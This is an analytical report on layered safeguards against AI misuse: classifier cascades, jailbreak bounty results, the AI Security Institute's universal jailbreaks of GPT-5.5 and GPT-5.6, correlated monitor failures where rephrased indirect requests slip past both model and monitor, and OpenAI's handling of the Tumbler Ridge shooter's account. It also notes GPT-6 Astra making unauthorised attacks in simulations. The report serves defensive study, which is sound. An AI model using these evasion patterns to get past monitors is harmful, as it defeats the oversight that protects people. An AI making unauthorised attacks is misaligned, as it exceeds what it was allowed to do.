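A position with a score of 4 then counts about 3,000 times as much in training as one with a score of −4, so the harmless opening has almost no influence. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange has a large influence. This weighting suits a system in which one flag cuts off the rest of the answer.

The team paid people to attack each design and counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

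| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attackers' queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about 29 times less compute than the separate classifiers in the first row. The paper's headline figure of 40 times compares it with the exchange classifier, which uses more compute than the separate classifiers.

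The size of the drop in refusals also depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent from 2025, but their rebuilt version of the 2025 design refused only 0.073 per cent of traffic. The final system refused slightly more traffic than the two intermediate designs.

There is encouraging but limited evidence that the final system is harder to beat. If it were no better than the first design, attackers would have found about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average in 198,000 queries. They would still have had about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none, assuming that each query was an independent try. The comparison is also imperfect because the designs guarded different models, and the team changed the questions and rewards partway through.

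No participant in the reward programme found a jailbreak that got either the two-stage cascade or the final system to answer all eight questions. Experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and considerable effort. A reward programme shows only what its participants managed in the time they spent, and more determined attackers may do better.

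### False alarms among ten million requests

A classifier with a low false-alarm rate can still raise many false alarms, because almost all requests are harmless. Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. If its classifier catches 95 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the rest, it will flag 95 harmful requests and about 50,000 harmless ones each day.

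The classifier then flags 95 harmful requests and about 50,000 harmless ones. Only 0.19 per cent of the flags are correct, or about one in 530. If one person can review 100 flags a day, the provider needs about 500 reviewers at work every day to read them all, and they will spend nearly all their time on innocent people. These numbers are invented, but changing them shows which ones matter most:

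| Assumption | Correct flags | False flags | Share correct | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 95 | 50,000 | 0.19% | about 500 |
| Classifier catches 99% | 99 | 50,000 | 0.20% | about 500 |
| False-alarm rate of 0.05% | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% | about 50 |
| 10,000 harmful requests a day | 9,500 | 49,950 | 16% | about 600 |

Catching almost every harmful request barely helps the reviewers. Cutting false alarms to a tenth reduces the number of reviewers needed by nine-tenths, but 98 per cent of the flags are still wrong. The last row shows that far more of the same classifier's flags are correct where abuse is common, so a provider cannot judge how useful its flags will be from a test in which half the examples are harmful.

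A provider with this much traffic can let software block requests without human review. The software would then block 50,000 harmless requests a day, which is tolerable if users can rephrase their questions but much less so if a flag leads to a ban. The provider can also add a second classifier, as Anthropic did. In the example, a first stage that passes on 5.5 per cent of traffic would send 550,000 suspicious exchanges a day to the second, far too many for people to review but manageable for software.

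Another option is to wait for several flags on one account before involving a person. OpenAI similarly escalates accounts that reach a set level of risk. Waiting would remove most false alarms if false alarms fell on users at random, but they probably don't. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A chemist may collect a dozen false flags in a week and look more suspicious than someone who asks one dangerous question.

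### The AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

Outside testers can show whether safeguards hold up against skilled attackers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the AI Security Institute tested the safeguards against the model's use for hacking before its release in April 2026. These safeguards included refusal training and a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier picked out conversations about computer security, and a second model checked whether each answer was dangerous enough to block.

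The institute found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps. Experts took six hours to develop it. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but the testers could not check whether the final configuration worked because the version OpenAI gave the institute had a configuration issue.

According to OpenAI's card, the configuration issue was only in the version provided to the institute, so the episode is evidence of a failed test rather than of unprotected customers. The card does not explain what was wrong. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* made the issue sound worse by placing it in the deployed version, which would mean that the public had used a faulty system. OpenAI also reports that its final launch configuration blocked every serious hacking jailbreak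 that other outside testers had found and OpenAI had verified. That result covers only attacks OpenAI already knew about, so it does not replace the institute's missing check.

The institute tested GPT-5.6 in rounds before its release in July 2026, and OpenAI improved the system between rounds in response to the jailbreaks the institute reported. The institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

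These hours do not measure how long a criminal would need, because OpenAI let the institute read the exact policy wording, the classifiers' decisions as they happened and the reasoning of the model that judges answers. Shah and colleagues recommend giving testers this kind of advantage. A criminal would have to guess most of this information and would probably take longer, but could also keep trying for months.

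OpenAI had also searched for weaknesses itself, using over 700,000 GPU-hours. It tested its best universal jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of tasks about software vulnerabilities. With blocking turned on, the jailbroken model solved 10 per cent of the tasks at first and none after OpenAI improved the safeguards. The final result covers only that jailbreak, and the institute's results suggest that others were not very hard to find.

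A jailbreak's usefulness also depends on how well the model still works under it. Cunningham and colleagues tried two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4, and its score on difficult science questions dropped from 74.2 per cent to 49 per cent with one and 32.3 per cent with the other. OpenAI's best jailbreak barely reduced performance. With blocking turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0 per cent of the CyberGym tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6 per cent without it. The institute's jailbreaks also appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact.

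Some of the institute's jailbreaks carried the model through long tasks of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which weakens one of OpenAI's arguments. The company worries less about a jailbreak for a single task, because a serious attack takes dozens or hundreds of turns. Needing a new jailbreak for each turn would demand far more effort from the attacker and make the model's work worse. This reasoning is reasonable for narrow jailbreaks, but against an attacker who has one that lasts through long tasks, OpenAI depends more on monitoring accounts and banning the attacker in time.

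The AI Security Institute has continued to work on attacks. Its *Updates on AISI's work* lists a February 2026 announcement of an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. As of late October 2026, the list has no title about a test of misuse safeguards on a named model later than GPT-5.6. A September post on GPT-6 Astra is about attacks that the model carried out in simulations without authorisation, which is misalignment rather than misuse.

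### Specification, component and configuration

When a harmful answer gets past a classifier, the engineers may have specified the wrong thing for it to detect, trained it badly, or failed to put it into effect. These faults need very different fixes, even though the user gets the same answer in each case.

A *wrong specification* lets harmful content through even if the classifier does exactly what its designers asked. The output classifier in Anthropic's 2025 design had to score answers without seeing the questions, so it would have passed some dangerous answers even if it had scored each one perfectly in isolation.

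Cunningham and colleagues fixed this largely by changing the classifier's task. They used their standard input classifier, without special training, to score whole exchanges, and attackers found high-risk jailbreaks at less than half the previous rate. This suggests that the main fault was in the specification, although the new system also checked answers with a larger model, and two jailbreaks are too few for a precise comparison. Anthropic had recognised the danger of weapons information and had meant to block it, so this was not a failure of hazard identification.

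A *weak component* is designed for the right task but performs it badly. GPT-5.6's monitoring system missed about one in five of the hacking examples in OpenAI's difficult test set, which the company had written to represent what the system should catch. More varied training examples or a larger classifier might help. Refusal training is also weak in this sense when a model has learned to refuse a kind of request but a jailbreak still gets it to answer.

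An investigator can tell a weak component from a wrong specification by giving a competent person the written rules and the whole conversation. If that person would block the answer under the rules, the component is weak. If the rules allow the answer, or forbid the classifier from using the part of the conversation that reveals the danger, the specification is wrong.

A classifier can also flag harmful output correctly but fail to stop it. During the 2025 tests of Anthropic's prototype, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues found that the output classifier had correctly flagged the harmful content. An implementation error, which retraining the classifier would not have fixed, had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens, roughly a paragraph, after the flag.

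When a classifier flags harmful answers but nothing blocks them, the fault can be hard to notice because the classifier's own records look normal. Anthropic measured the refusal rate of its 2026 system in a *shadow deployment*, in which a system scores real traffic without acting on it. If engineers left a classifier in this mode by mistake after launch, its logs would fill with correct flags while every harmful answer reached the user. They could catch the mistake by sending a known forbidden request through the live product and checking that the product blocks it.

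A classifier's threshold can be wrong because someone entered it incorrectly or because engineers chose a poor value. If engineers chose 0.7 and someone typed 7.0, no score can reach the threshold and the classifier has no effect. If they chose 0.7 and it lets too much through, the classifier is working as intended, but the engineers chose the wrong value. An investigator can distinguish these cases with a record of the score, the threshold in use, the threshold that engineers approved and what the software did next.

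## Whether the layers fail together

A provider can tolerate a faulty classifier if another layer stops what the classifier misses. The other layer adds less protection if the two tend to miss the same requests.

### Multiplying miss rates

Suppose a model answers 10 per cent of harmful requests and a classifier misses 10 per cent of harmful requests. If the failures are independent, the classifier also misses 10 per cent of the harmful requests the model answers, so 1 per cent get past both layers. This multiplication is the usual argument for layering, although *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

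If the failures are not independent, the share of requests that both layers miss is

P = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and r is the correlation between the misses. It is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when both layers miss exactly the same requests. In the example, the square root comes to 0.09, so a correlation of 0.4 adds 3.6 percentage points and P rises from 1 per cent to 4.6 per cent. At a correlation of 1, P is 10 per cent and the second layer adds nothing.

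Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested safeguards on 560 dangerous actions that an AI agent might propose, such as harmful computer commands. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5 per cent of the actions. If their misses were independent, about 1.1 per cent of the actions would be missed by both, but 5.2 per cent were, a correlation of about 0.43. When Yang paired one of the judges with a set of 174 fixed text-matching rules, 1.3 per cent were missed by both, close to the 1.4 per cent expected if the misses were independent.

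The rules and the judges work in very different ways, which may explain why their misses overlapped so little. Yang cautions that the data do not establish that the two fail independently, since the rules and the judge missed only seven actions together. Using judges from different companies didn't help much, because their misses were about as correlated as those of judges from one company. Nobody in the experiment was trying to evade the safeguards, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them.

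### The catch rate after the first layer fails

To judge a second layer, a provider needs to know how many of the first layer's misses it catches. Suppose users send 1,000 harmful requests. The model refuses 900, and a monitor, a classifier that checks requests separately, catches 850 of the same 1,000.

| | Monitor catches | Monitor misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model refuses | 830 | 70 | 900 |
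| Model answers | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The monitor catches 850 of the 1,000 requests, or 85 per cent. If it caught the same share of the 100 requests that the model answered, 15 would get through. It catches only 20 of them, so 80 get through. The other 830 catches improve the monitor's result in a test report, but the model would have stopped those requests anyway.

Improving one layer can leave the layers' combined miss rate unchanged. Yang added rules for cloud computing to the rule set and cut its miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 per cent. The new rules caught no action that had got past any group of three judges, because the judges already caught the actions those rules covered.

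Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, looked for this weakness in monitors that anyone can download or build. The experiment used 647 harmful requests from public test sets. Each had three versions asking for the same thing, an indirect one that implies the aim, a direct one, and a blunt one that states the aim openly. Karne gave each version to Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT eight times and counted it as answered if the model complied at least once. The model answered 12 of the blunt versions, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones.

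The model refused 344 requests in their blunt version but answered them in a softer one. For 86 per cent of these requests, two automated graders both rated at least one answer harmful when they compared it with the original request, so the softer wording had not simply turned the requests into innocent questions.

Karne set each monitor to flag 1 per cent of harmless prompts. The first two columns of figures below are for the indirect versions.

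| Monitor | Caught, of requests the model refused | Caught, of requests the model answered | Missed, of the 344 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 261 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 321 |

Every monitor did better on the requests the model refused, although the difference was small for gpt-oss-safeguard. A conventional test could also lead a provider to choose the wrong monitor. On the direct versions, the attention probe flagged 94 per cent of all requests and gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 74 per cent, but the probe missed far more of the 344.

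These results come from single messages in English. Karne repeated the main tests on a second model, Qwen3-32B, with similar results, but did not test the private classifiers of companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Language models wrote most of the versions. Human annotators agreed that nearly all of the versions kept the original intent. They usually picked out the indirect version, but often disagreed with the intended order of the other two.

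### Common-cause failures

Karne proposes that the model and the monitors both treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. To test this, Karne took the average difference between Qwen3Guard's internal activations for indirect and blunt versions of requests, and added it to the activations while the monitor read indirect requests. The text stayed the same, but the share of answered requests that the monitor flagged rose from 26 to 100 per cent. A random change of the same size made no difference. This was one experiment on one monitor, so it supports the explanation but does not prove it for the other monitors.

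Engineers call the failure of several layers for one shared reason a *common-cause failure*. They often measure it with a *beta factor*, which Yang defines as the probability that a common cause makes the other layers fail too. If two layers each miss 10 per cent of requests, and a fifth of the first layer's misses have a cause that also defeats the second, both will miss at least 2 per cent of requests. That is twice the 1 per cent expected if the layers failed independently, and any misses that coincide by chance would add to it.

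Layers can also fail together without sharing a flaw, because some harmful requests are harder to stop than others. Yang cites work by Eckhardt and Lee showing that such variation in difficulty is enough to make separately developed programs fail on the same cases. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tried to distinguish the effects of shared flaws from differences in difficulty. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model, and ran an automated attack with 100 harmful requests against each in turn. The safeguards included text filters, probes, a system prompt that encouraged refusal, and a *guard model*, which is a language model trained to classify harmful text.

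For each pair of safeguards, Alotaibi and Ahmed measured whether the attack succeeded on the same requests. Excluding the guard model, which blocked almost everything, the correlations ran from 0.49 to 0.65. These correlations are not clear evidence of a shared weakness, because when they attacked the model three times with no safeguards, the results had an average correlation of 0.62 with one another. No pair's correlation was distinguishable from that level, and the difficulty of the individual requests accounted for 71 per cent of the average association.

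The safeguards were not independent, but the experiment gives no evidence that similarity between any two of them was the cause. An earlier version of the experiment could have made safeguards look more alike than they were, because attacks on different safeguards could repeat the same search. The corrected version gives each attack its own random starting point.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked the safeguards in combination:

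| Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| Strongest of the six, without the guard model | 65% |
| All six, without the guard model | 57% |
| Guard model alone | 3% |
| All seven | 2% |

The six layers helped, but less than a provider would have expected from testing them separately. In separate attacks on each layer, 47 per cent of the requests got past all six, but 57 per cent got past the layers combined.

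With the guard model in place, the other six layers made no measurable difference. But the guard model's result depended on the attack. When another AI model rewrote the requests, 19 per cent got past it, even though this second attack made about a thirtieth as many attempts as the first. All seven layers also refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts that resembled the harmful ones, while the model without them refused eight.

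Vicuna is much weaker than current commercial models, and each attack used a single message. The method also works only when safeguards fail fairly often. On the more resistant Llama 2, attacks on the bare model succeeded so rarely that the correlations between safeguards were too unstable to interpret. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how strongly failures are correlated in the best-defended commercial systems.

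### Repeated attempts

Miss rates usually describe one attempt, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

An attacker with a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Correlation between layers raises the chance per attempt. In the earlier two-layer example, an attacker needs 100 attempts on average when the layers are independent and about 22 when the correlation is 0.4. If the provider closes the account after ten attempts, the attacker's chance of success is about 10 per cent with independent layers and 38 per cent with correlated ones.

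Real attempts are not independent in this way. As Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, requests differ in difficulty and attackers adapt. An average success rate of 1 per cent could mean that one request in a hundred always works and the other 99 never do. In that case, repeating any of those 99 requests would not help.

Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an old, small model, without a jailbreak. When they sent each request once, their AI evaluator counted no successes. When they sent each request 100 times, unchanged, it counted at least one success for half of the requests. The true figure may be lower, because some of the answers were incoherent or off the subject, and the evaluator had 100 chances per request to make a mistake. Even so, one refusal is weak evidence that a model will always refuse.

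Later attempts may also add less than the formula predicts. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) includes an automated attack that refines its prompt step by step. Of the attack's 477 successes against Fable 5, 247 came at the first step, and new successes had dropped sharply by the third. Extrapolating from the first step with the formula would therefore overestimate what a long attack achieves. But early successes also leave the provider less time to notice the attacker and close the account.

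McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) found in *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* that attackers do far better when they can tell which layer stopped them. They advise providers to give every refusal the same format and response time, whichever layer produced it. They also recommend keeping the models used as filters separate from those offered to the public, presumably so that attackers cannot practise on the filters, and testing the complete system against attacks designed for several layers. However, identical refusals give innocent users no hint about what to change in a blocked question.

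### Reviewers who see only what classifiers flag

Human reviewers usually see only the conversations that a classifier has flagged, so they rarely get the chance to catch what it misses, even though they are unlikely to share its blind spots. Suppose there are 100 harmful conversations. If the classifier flags 80 and the reviewers correctly identify 90 per cent of those, they catch 72 and the other 28 get through.

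When one layer examines only what another passes to it, their catch rates multiply. The classifier catches 80 per cent and the reviewers catch 90 per cent of what they see, so together they catch 72 per cent (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72). Better reviewers could raise the total to 80 per cent at most, because they never see the remaining 20. Multiplying the miss rates of 20 and 10 per cent would give the expectation that only 2 per cent get through, but that calculation assumes that the reviewers read everything.

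Anthropic's two-stage classifiers have the same limit, because the second stage cannot catch an exchange that the first let pass. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first stage of their cascade to flag the vast majority of known attacks, which sent about 10 per cent of all traffic to the second. A classifier that feeds a human review queue has to be more selective, so it will miss more attacks.

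The measured quality of a hard safeguard can also depend on a soft one. One judge in Yang's experiment, GPT-5.5, often referred dangerous actions to a person instead of allowing or blocking them. It missed 1.4 per cent of the actions if those referrals count as catches, but 9.8 per cent if nobody acts on them. The team in the example stops 36 harmful conversations instead of 72 if false flags leave it time for only half its queue.

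Reviewers depend less on the classifier when they have another source of cases, such as user reports or the investigators who watch hacker forums. Reading random conversations is a less promising way to catch anyone. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, as in the earlier example of ten million requests a day, a random sample of 1,000 will usually contain no harmful requests.

### The case for layering

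Correlation reduces the value of a second layer but rarely removes it. At a correlation of 0.4, the second layer in the first example still cuts the miss rate from 10 per cent to 4.6 per cent. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that an added layer helps whenever it blocks anything the first lets through. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* gives the example of nuclear power, where operators need reliable plants but also surveillance and emergency plans in case the plants fail.

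These arguments support having more than one layer, but they don't show that every extra layer is worth adding. In Karne's tests, gpt-oss-safeguard missed 153 of the 344 requests. Adding WildGuard cut the misses to 108 but raised the false-alarm rate from 1 to 1.8 per cent. When Karne instead used gpt-oss-safeguard alone and loosened its threshold to allow about as many false alarms as the pair, it missed 116, nearly as few as the two monitors together.

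When Karne limited the pair to a combined false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the pair missed 163, more than gpt-oss-safeguard alone. This was mainly because each monitor had to use a stricter standard for flagging to stay within the shared limit. Correlation played only a small part, since the pair would have missed about 149 even if the monitors' misses had been independent. A provider should therefore compare a new layer with the improvement it could get from an existing one for the same money and false-alarm rate.

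Engineers can sometimes remove a common cause of failure instead of adding a layer. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on indirect, direct and blunt versions of both harmful and harmless requests. In tests on requests not used in training, it then caught 89 per cent of the indirect harmful requests that the model answered, up from 24 per cent. But it also flagged 9.4 per cent of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer program, up from 0.4 per cent. Further changes to the training reduced that to 4.8 per cent.

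A new layer is most likely to help if it uses different evidence or a different method. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe, which reads the model's activations, and a separate classifier seemed to pick up complementary signals, and that combining them could give stronger protection than either alone. But the new layer also has to be good at the task. Yang's text-matching rules overlapped little with the judges, yet they missed 53 per cent of the dangerous actions in a set covering cloud systems and other areas the rules were not written for.

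In the ambulance case, a second classifier that reads the same story about a load test may well classify the request as harmless too. A check on whether the man has any connection with the telephone line he wants to test would not depend on how convincing his story is.

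## Procedures that exist and are not carried out

A reviewer could find out within minutes whether the man has any connection with the telephone line, and a company could add that check to its instructions in one sentence. But the instruction protects nobody if no reviewer ever follows it. People who say after an incident that a procedure failed may mean several things besides neglect. Eight months before the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, OpenAI staff reviewed the attacker's ChatGPT account, and the company and the victims' families now disagree in court about what went wrong in that review.

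### Five situations

Suppose a classifier flags the ambulance man's account, and he still gets his plan and carries it out. The company's handling of the flag could have gone wrong in five ways:

| Situation | In the ambulance case | What needs repair |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure existed | Nobody had written down what to do with flags about emergency services | The missing instructions |
| A procedure existed, but nobody started it | Reviewers had to open the queue every day and did not | Staffing and supervision |
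| Staff started it, but a superior overruled them | A reviewer recommended calling the police and a manager said no | The rules on who decides, and on what grounds |
| Staff followed it, but its threshold was wrong | The rule required a date for the attack, and the man had not given one | The rule |
| Staff reached a decision, but nothing enforced it | The company closed his account and he opened another | The follow-up |

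An unused procedure, strictly speaking, is one that a company had but neglected to carry out. If no procedure existed, the company either knew of the danger and left a gap in its design, or had not recognised the danger. A rule with the wrong threshold is also a design fault, like a badly chosen classifier threshold, except that people apply the rule. When a banned user returns, the cause may be poor software or a search that staff should have made and didn't. A step that someone attempts but cannot finish, such as the AI Security Institute's check of GPT-5.5's final configuration, is not an unused procedure either.

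Overruling is harder to classify because it depends on who had the power to decide. If the instructions let reviewers recommend a call to the police but leave the decision to a manager, a manager who says no has followed the procedure, even if he judged badly. If the instructions require a reviewer who finds a credible threat to call the police, and the manager forbids it, nobody has taken a step that the company required. That meets the definition, even though the reviewer remembered the rule and wanted to follow it.

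It seems better to count this kind of overruling as an unused procedure and record the reason. Otherwise, a company could avoid that classification by having a manager forbid the step instead of letting everyone forget it. One reason to keep even this kind separate is that reminders and extra staff would not have helped a reviewer who already wanted to make the call. Either way, an investigator needs the instructions in force that day and the name of the person with authority to decide. OpenAI has not published either for Tumbler Ridge.

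### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then shot dead five students and an educational assistant at the town's secondary school before killing herself. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* reports 27 injured.

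The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago* reports that OpenAI's automated system flagged the suspect's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for what the company called "furtherance of violent activities". In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote that the account then went to human review. The reviewers had to decide whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI concluded that she had broken the policy and closed the account, but it did not contact the police because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". The Independent describes the test as whether a case involves an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others.

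About a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the conversations, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026), which relays *Wall Street Journal* reporting. Some saw signs of "an imminent risk of serious harm to others" and recommended contacting Canadian police. Leadership decided against it, and a spokesperson later said the company had applied a "higher threshold" for reporting.

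Van Rootselaar then used a second account. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but that the company discovered this account only after her name became public. It then gave the account to the police. In September 2026 Mark Follman, a journalist at *Mother Jones* who had seen large parts of her ChatGPT history, reported that she had got round the safeguards while using the second account. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers told the court that her use fell from about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three from November, and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. A fall in the number of messages is weak evidence that someone has become less dangerous. The absence of the school's name matters more, because without it a warning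 from OpenAI would have been less likely to lead police to the right building.

With advice from outside experts, OpenAI has since loosened its test for referring users to the police, which no longer requires a user to have named a target, a means and a time. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered that account today. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic checks of the thresholds for automatically flagging possible violence. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. The Next Web objects that all these changes are voluntary and that OpenAI can reverse them at any time.

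### The lawsuits

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April. Another 30 people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed complaints on 2 September (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the new suits on OpenAI, which he said had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province sued later that month. It wants damages for its costs and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026).

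According to Edelson PC (2026), the law firm leading the families' case, the complaints allege that an OpenAI safety team judged Van Rootselaar a real and specific danger to others and wanted the company to alert the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that leadership overruled it. The September complaints add that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy under Chris Lehane, rejected the recommendation. One complaint alleges that Lehane or someone in his chain of command made the decision and that Altman ratified it, but only "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes without direct knowledge.

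OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Bond that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision. He said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that political or public relations considerations play no part in their work. The statements Bond quotes do not establish whether investigators recommended a referral or, if they did, who turned it down.

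By November, 41 suits were before Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley in the federal court for northern California. McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, reports that OpenAI and Altman have asked her to dismiss them all, arguing that they had no duty to warn the police and that the US Constitution's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California case that obliges psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. It also wants the cases heard in British Columbia, but the individual plaintiffs say that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the account was based in California.

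In the latest ruling, on 3 December, Corley rejected most of OpenAI's request to keep the chat records sealed, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). She ordered the complaints filed publicly by 8 December with few redactions, and told the parties to negotiate what to remove from the complete logs. A hearing on moving the cases to Canada was due on 17 December. As of early December she had not ruled on the motion to dismiss. If she accepts that OpenAI had no duty to warn anyone, the claims that depend on that duty could end without a finding on who decided what in June 2025.

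### Classifying the police decision

OpenAI's version amounts to an argument that its staff did what they were supposed to do:

1. In June 2025, OpenAI had a procedure for deciding when to refer a user to the police.
2. Its staff applied that procedure to Van Rootselaar's account.
3. The conversations did not meet the procedure's test.
4. OpenAI therefore carried out the procedure, and the answer was no.

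The plaintiffs have little reason to dispute the first premise, since their own case depends on OpenAI having a way to refer users to the police. Both sides also say that people examined the account and considered contacting the police. This supports the second premise and rules out the simplest kind of unused procedure, in which nobody reviews the flag.

They disagree about the third premise. If it is true, the failure lay in the threshold. O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would refer the same account today supports this reading, because only the criteria have changed. But her statement would also be true if the old criteria, properly applied, had already called for a referral. The reviewers who wanted to call the police reportedly described "an imminent risk of serious harm to others", which is almost the wording of the test itself. They may have applied the company's standard and concluded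 that the account met it.

The word "imminent" creates a further difficulty. The attack came eight months after the review, so even a reviewer who knew in June that it would happen in February could have argued that it was not imminent. A test for imminence can therefore work as intended and still exclude the warnings that would give the police the most time.

The plaintiffs allege that trained staff found the threat credible and recommended referring it to the police, but executives refused. Whether the referral was an unused procedure depends on who had the authority to decide. The complaints also allege that Lehane and Altman approve referral decisions. If OpenAI's rules gave them that authority, the company followed its procedure even on the plaintiffs' account, and their real complaint is that the wrong people decided for the wrong reasons. If the rules required the company to report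 any threat its investigators found credible, the executives blocked a required step, and the referral was an unused procedure. The plaintiffs don't need to show which it was to win, since a company can be negligent while following its own rules.

On the present evidence, a badly chosen threshold or an overruled recommendation explains the police decision better than neglect does. The first two may both have contributed, for instance if executives insisted on a stricter reading of a vague test. The company's internal review records could settle much of this, since the chat logs alone would show what the reviewers read but not what they recommended. *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US* (Capriel, 2026) reports that the province counts both the records and the logs among the most important evidence.

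Neglect is more plausible in what happened after the ban. OpenAI closed the account but did not keep the user from using a second one. If its software for detecting returning users could not connect the two accounts, that was an engineering fault. But the second account may also have raised flags. Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, reports that OpenAI declined to tell Follman whether its systems had ever flagged that account and, if so, what it did. Edelson PC says the complaints allege that the company "again did nothing". OpenAI told Bond that it did not know of the account until after the shooting, which would be consistent with no flag or with a flag that nobody read. An unread flag would be an unused procedure in the strict sense.

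OpenAI may also have missed a chance to reconsider the first account. In her letter of 26 February 2026, O'Leary wrote that the work with outside experts on the referral criteria took place "several months" earlier, so OpenAI may have loosened the criteria before the attack. She does not mention anyone rereading old cases under the new criteria. If OpenAI had no rule requiring this, the procedure was missing rather than unused. Rereading every banned account would be a large job, but a company could reread only the cases where a reviewer had recommended calling the police.

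### The case for a high threshold

A lower threshold would have led to a police warning in this case, but also to warnings about many people who were never going to hurt anyone. OpenAI points out that people discuss violence with ChatGPT because they are frightened by the news, writing fiction or trying to understand an event. A wrong referral gives the police a private conversation and may bring armed officers to the home of someone in distress. People who expect that may stop confiding in a chatbot, including some it would have directed to a crisis line.

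Suppose p is the probability that a user will carry out an attack, H is the harm that a referral prevents if he would have attacked, and C is the harm it does if he would not. A referral does more good than harm on average when

pH > (1 − p)C, which is the same as p > C ÷ (C + H)

If referring a would-be attacker prevents 99 times as much harm as referring an innocent person causes, the company should refer anyone whose probability of attacking exceeds 1 per cent. Out of every 100 people referred at that level, 99 would be innocent. If the police can stop only one attack in ten, because the warning is vague or the law gives them no grounds to intervene, referring a would-be attacker prevents a tenth as much harm on average, and the threshold rises to about 9 per cent. A company with good reason to doubt that referrals work can therefore defend a fairly high threshold without valuing its reputation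 above anybody's life.

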